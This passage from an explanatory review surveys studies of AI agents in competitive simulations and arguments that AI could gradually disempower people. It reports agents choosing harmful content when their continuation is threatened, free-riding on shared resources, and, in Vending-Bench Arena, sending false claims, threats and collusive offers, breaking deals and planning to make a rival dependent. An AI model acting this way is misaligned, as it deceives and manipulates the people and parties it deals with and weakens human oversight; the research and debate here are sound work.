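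### Agents under pressure to survive

Instructions can change a model's behaviour without further training. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose which meme about a news event to post in a simulated online community. The score depended on the community's votes. Some memes contained harmful content, such as slurs or calls for violence. In one version, an agent could continue only if it reached a financial target.

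All ten models chose harmful pictures more often under this threat, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39% to 61%. The change appeared in the first round, before the agents had lost anything. But when three of the models advised a client instead of investing for themselves, they chose harmful pictures 9.1 points more often still, so the effect doesn't require a threat to the agent itself.

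Sakib and colleagues built the simulation so that harmful pictures usually had the highest potential score, though moderators removed some of them. The agents did not know about this scoring advantage, but they knew moderators might remove harmful content. The harmful strategy still often failed. Six of the ten models earned a lower return under the threat than without it, and when agents competed directly, the more ethical ones finished higher overall. The agents may have assumed that offensive content brings a higher return than it does.

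### Sharing a resource

In other experiments, agents do better as a group if they hold back. Suppose five agents fish in a lake that holds 100 tonnes, and whatever they leave each month doubles, up to 100 tonnes again. If each takes 10 tonnes, the lake recovers fully. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tonnes after one month and 40 after two, and runs out in the third. (The numbers are invented.)

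In GovSim, a 2024 test, most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a shared resource, according to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026). In that paper's experiments, agents overused a shared energy supply and left themselves worse off. More careful reasoning may not help. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models designed to reason before answering became free-riders in public goods games, in which everyone gains if all contribute but each player gains more by keeping their money. People's contributions in such games also tend to start high and then decline.

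Some models do cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models played competitive games in similar ways, but their willingness to cooperate differed by a factor of 48. That willingness also changed from one generation of models to the next, so testing one model is a poor way to predict how its successor will behave.

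### Rival vending businesses

The most detailed evidence on competing agents comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs. Typically, four agents run vending machines at the same location for a simulated year and try to make the most profit. They can email one another, and their instructions don't mention honesty.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails from 20 such contests between 13 models. It classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned because they contained false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts at collusion. About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false claims, mostly about past payments or deliveries, and many of these could be honest mistakes. Summaries of the agents' reasoning were available for 131 of the emails with false claims, and none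 showed an intention to mislead, though a summary can leave this out. In 69 emails that had seemed harmless, the reasoning showed that the agent was knowingly misrepresenting something.

An agent's odds of sending a rival a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if that rival had recently sent it one. That is equivalent to a chance of about 15.5% instead of 10%. The odds were also higher when an agent was short of stock, but that result was weaker when other AI judges classified the emails. Falling revenue had no detectable association with such emails, though the data on it were sparse. More capable models were neither more nor less likely to send them. These findings are all correlations, so they don't establish what caused the emails.

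In June 2026, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 had returned to deceptive tactics that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, had largely given up. Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer and dictate its prices. Its reasoning mentioned "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". This comes close to this report's definition of dominance, although its instructions were only to make a profit.

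In July, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing simulated vending machines, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechFeed reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 also offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Yet Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had reported less deception from Opus 5 than from its other recent models. A standard safety audit may miss behaviour that appears only when an agent competes for a year, or the model may have treated the contest as a game and might behave differently with real customers.

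Honest agents can also win. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-5.5 had beaten Claude Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, while Claude lied to suppliers and refused refunds, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). Altman was praising his own company's product, but he cited Andon Labs' results.

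## Could the same pressures disempower people across whole societies?

The agents in the vending contests competed for imaginary customers, but some researchers fear that AI systems built to win profit, votes or attention could one day run so much of a real society that its people could no longer steer it. People would give up control in small steps that each made sense to whoever took them, so nobody would have to seize power.

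### Getting what can be measured

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an early version of this argument. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is much harder, because no quick measurement would show whether he had decided well. Machine learning lets organisations test many more strategies, but only against results they can measure, so Christiano expects it to increase the advantage that easily measured goals already have over others.

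Police forces, for example, might use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. Eventually they would do this by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Companies that maximised profit would end up manipulating customers and capturing regulators. For a while, people would notice and choose better proxies. Christiano thinks choosing them would in time become too complicated for human reasoning, and people would hand the task to systems that also pursued something measurable. Many people would be getting richer, so experts could disagree in good faith about whether anything had gone wrong.

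The early part of Christiano's forecast resembles what happened with medical spending and social media engagement, but its claim that repairs will stop working is doubtful. The maker of the health software removed most of the disparity in its scores after researchers with access to medical records found the cause. For such repairs to stop working, outsiders would have to lose either those records or the ability to understand them.

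### Institutions that stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people influence them deliberately, through actions such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter even more than deliberate action, and that it is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

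In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers' pay has made up about 60% for over a century. People earn money by making things for one another, and what they buy largely determines what companies produce. If AI did most of the work, workers would no longer receive most of the money, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

Governments need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve as police and soldiers, and police and soldiers can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits with a "rentier state", which is funded by outside income such as oil revenue. In such a state, citizens who pay little or no tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its income to keep the elite and the army loyal.

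Cultures depend on people too. An ideology that ruined its followers usually disappeared with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues cite as an early example "Sydney", a volatile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their texts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, but the persona spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

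The paper describes a milder outcome, "relative disempowerment", in which people may live comfortably but have little say over the economy, culture or government. In the more extreme outcome, "absolute disempowerment", they may struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

### From lost wages to lost political weight

One route to the milder outcome begins with falling wages. In the invented country below, which taxes wages and profits at 30%, AI doubles output but cuts total wages by two thirds.

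| $ billion | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Wages after tax | 420 | 140 |
| Tax on wages | 180 | 60 |
| Tax on profits | 120 | 540 |
| Share of tax revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 10% |

Workers have lost $280 billion, but the government collects an extra $300 billion, so it can repay them in full and have $20 billion left. But workers then get two thirds of their income from a government that gets only a tenth of its revenue from taxing their wages. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden. Redistribution solves the economic problem, but it makes people depend more on the government treating them well.

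A government in this position has less to gain from a skilled workforce, and so less reason to pay for education or make concessions to voters. The companies that earn the profits can spend some on lobbying and shaping public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. If the government has also automated surveillance and policing, protests become much less effective. Elections might continue, but politicians could increasingly rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them.

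Each step makes the next one easier but not inevitable, since a government that can ignore its citizens may still choose not to. Kulveit and colleagues use competition to explain why the next step would follow, much as Alexander does with Moloch and Critch does with agent-agnostic processes. They expect companies and countries that keep people in charge to fall behind those that don't. Rules could relieve this pressure, but only if enough countries adopted them.

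Wages may be a poor early sign of disempowerment. In the paper's simplified model, which draws on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages would therefore not refute the argument, which makes it harder to test.

### Harms that worsen one another

The philosopher Adam Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes a route to catastrophe that does not depend on any single chain. The model makes three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, these will interact, and the total could be large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential. For two harms A and B, the second claim is

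harm(A and B together) is much greater than harm(A alone) + harm(B alone)

Suppose that job losses would do 10 units of damage by themselves and disinformation 5. If misled voters then blocked help for the unemployed, the total might be 40 instead of 15. (The numbers are invented.)

Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to respond, and that no AI agent has insatiable goals. A catastrophe could therefore happen without an AI that seeks power. Some of the harms in the model, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, involve people with bad intentions, so accidents and falling wages are better examples of unintended harm. Bales leaves AI's benefits aside and aims to show only that the scenario is plausible enough to investigate.

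In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) points out that the upheaval of the industrial revolution led governments to build welfare states because they feared socialist revolutions. Carvalho worries that governments would not respond this way again if the rich no longer needed workers or soldiers.

Carvalho explores a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome. In this scenario, governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies use this advantage to absorb other industries, such as energy and logistics, until they can punish a country by cutting off its access to AI. Elites dismantle public education and see no reason to support a basic income. People stop learning skills because they expect machines to outcompete them, and human productivity collapses. The scenario depends partly on AI remaining expensive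 to develop. If rivals could catch up cheaply, the leading companies would find it much harder to dominate the economy.

Carvalho sees the closest precedent in colonialism's cultural devastation of Indigenous societies. The comparison shows how a people can lose its livelihood, traditions and place in the world all at once, but it is a poor guide to harm without ill will, because colonisers deliberately took land and used force. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate their milder outcome with the Indigenous peoples of North America today. Modern tools have helped these peoples produce and share more of their art, yet they remain marginal in the countries where they live.

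The two papers also differ on who would end up in charge. Carvalho fears it would be a small human elite, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think even the elite could lose control. Carvalho also thinks economic output could shrink dramatically, while Kulveit and colleagues think rapid growth could hide the loss of control.

### Could law, ownership and votes hold?

All these scenarios assume that people need economic leverage to keep their rights. Pensioners seem to be a counterexample. Most no longer work, but courts protect their property and politicians compete for their votes. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one despite earning a great deal from it. A democracy that taxed AI profits and gave every citizen a share might survive in the same way.

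Someone who accepts the disempowerment argument can reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and that Norway still needs its people to run its courts, ministries and army. A better test would be a country whose government needed neither its citizens' work nor their obedience. No such country has existed, so history cannot show whether rights would survive there.

Ownership might protect people too, since anyone with shares in AI companies would profit without working. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people comfortable, but they cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. If a family's savings grow by 5% a year while the economy grows by 20%, after 20 years the savings will be worth 2.7 times as much, but their size relative to the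 economy will have fallen to 7% of what it was.

This supports the milder outcome better than the extreme one, because many aristocrats who lost influence stayed rich. As long as people own and control every company, any power that workers lose goes to other people, which is closer to Carvalho's scenario. For humanity as a whole to lose control, AI systems would have to direct wealth in practice, perhaps by making decisions too quickly for the legal owners to supervise.

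### Slow adoption and human control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will make human work unnecessary. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned whole factories around it, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations and laws to adapt to AI at a similar pace. They think that as machines take over some tasks, people will move to others, especially telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it.

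Narayanan and Kapoor also answer the argument from competition. Steamboat operators, mining companies and meatpackers once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the cost. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo had the best safety record and pulled ahead of its rivals, while Cruise lost its licence. They concede that social media turned out differently, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular feed. Harm to rejected job applicants and underpaid drivers is similarly hard to trace to software, because no event as obvious as a crash reveals it.

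Narayanan and Kapoor take inequality, concentrated power and democratic decline very seriously but think these risks are "unlikely to be existential". But they leave military AI out of their analysis, and the argument about disempowerment depends heavily on whether governments automate their armies and police. Slow adoption gives institutions time to respond, but it also makes each step easier to accept, so it is only a partial answer to gradual disempowerment.

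*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Even if so, that is not evidence against its argument. Scott Alexander's reply makes the more substantial point that AI might start to build better AI and improve very quickly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a better design would not remove obstacles outside the laboratory, such as regulation and the need to reform institutions. They admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI does begin to improve itself.

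Bales, the philosopher behind the polycrisis model, gives another reason for doubt in an earlier paper, *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024). The paper distinguishes three losses. Under domination, AI systems use illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation leaves people unable to build good lives, and disenfranchisement leaves humanity without influence over how civilisation develops. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of these losses would require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

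That paper is about AI systems that actively seize power, so it is not a direct reply to Kulveit and colleagues, but its point about evidence still applies. AI could weaken the bargaining position of many workers by replacing only some others, but it would have to run companies, ministries and armies with almost no human help before humanity lost all its influence.

### What is visible so far

People disagree even about how much work AI is replacing now. In a 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan argued that AI has so far changed jobs more than it has removed them. Employment of radiologists has grown, despite a famous prediction a decade ago that they would almost disappear within five years. Narayanan also said that the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. This appears to conflict with the 2025 essay, in which Narayanan and Kapoor listed translators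 among the few occupations with substantial job losses. The total number of jobs can also stay stable while newcomers find fewer openings.

Software engineers took up AI early. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of their work, and that AI has not reduced the rest, such as working out what customers need and taking responsibility for the result. If AI did that third instantly, an engineer could finish at most 1.5 times as much work. The limit would rise if AI took over the other tasks. Narayanan's team found that over about two years, AI agents' accuracy rose sharply while their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. The slow improvement in reliability helps explain why companies still need people to check the work, but it does not show that they always will.

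The concentration of investment is easier to see. In February 2026, the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) reported that the four biggest platform companies had announced $650 billion of AI investment. A week later, Evans (2026) wrote that OpenAI was telling investors it would spend $600 billion on infrastructure by 2030. Nvidia was investing $30 billion in OpenAI, and Anthropic reportedly expected to pay its cloud providers $180 billion by 2029 to train and run its models. A few companies are therefore one another's investors, suppliers and customers. This spending fits Carvalho's condition that advanced AI must be expensive, but it does not by itself establish market power. These companies compete with one another, and investors worry that the money will not pay off.

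The incentives that Kulveit and colleagues describe are visible too. AI companies have reason to oppose some regulation, and governments compete to develop the technology. It remains conjecture that most people's work will lose its value, that governments will then neglect their citizens, and that people will be unable to reverse the process. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws.

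The smaller cases show that software can worsen people's terms in a single market or public service, but in those cases institutions still depended on people. Uber needed drivers, and journalists, courts and regulators could investigate the companies. None of the studies measured what happens when employers and governments stop needing people, or whether harm in one part of society weakens the protections in another.
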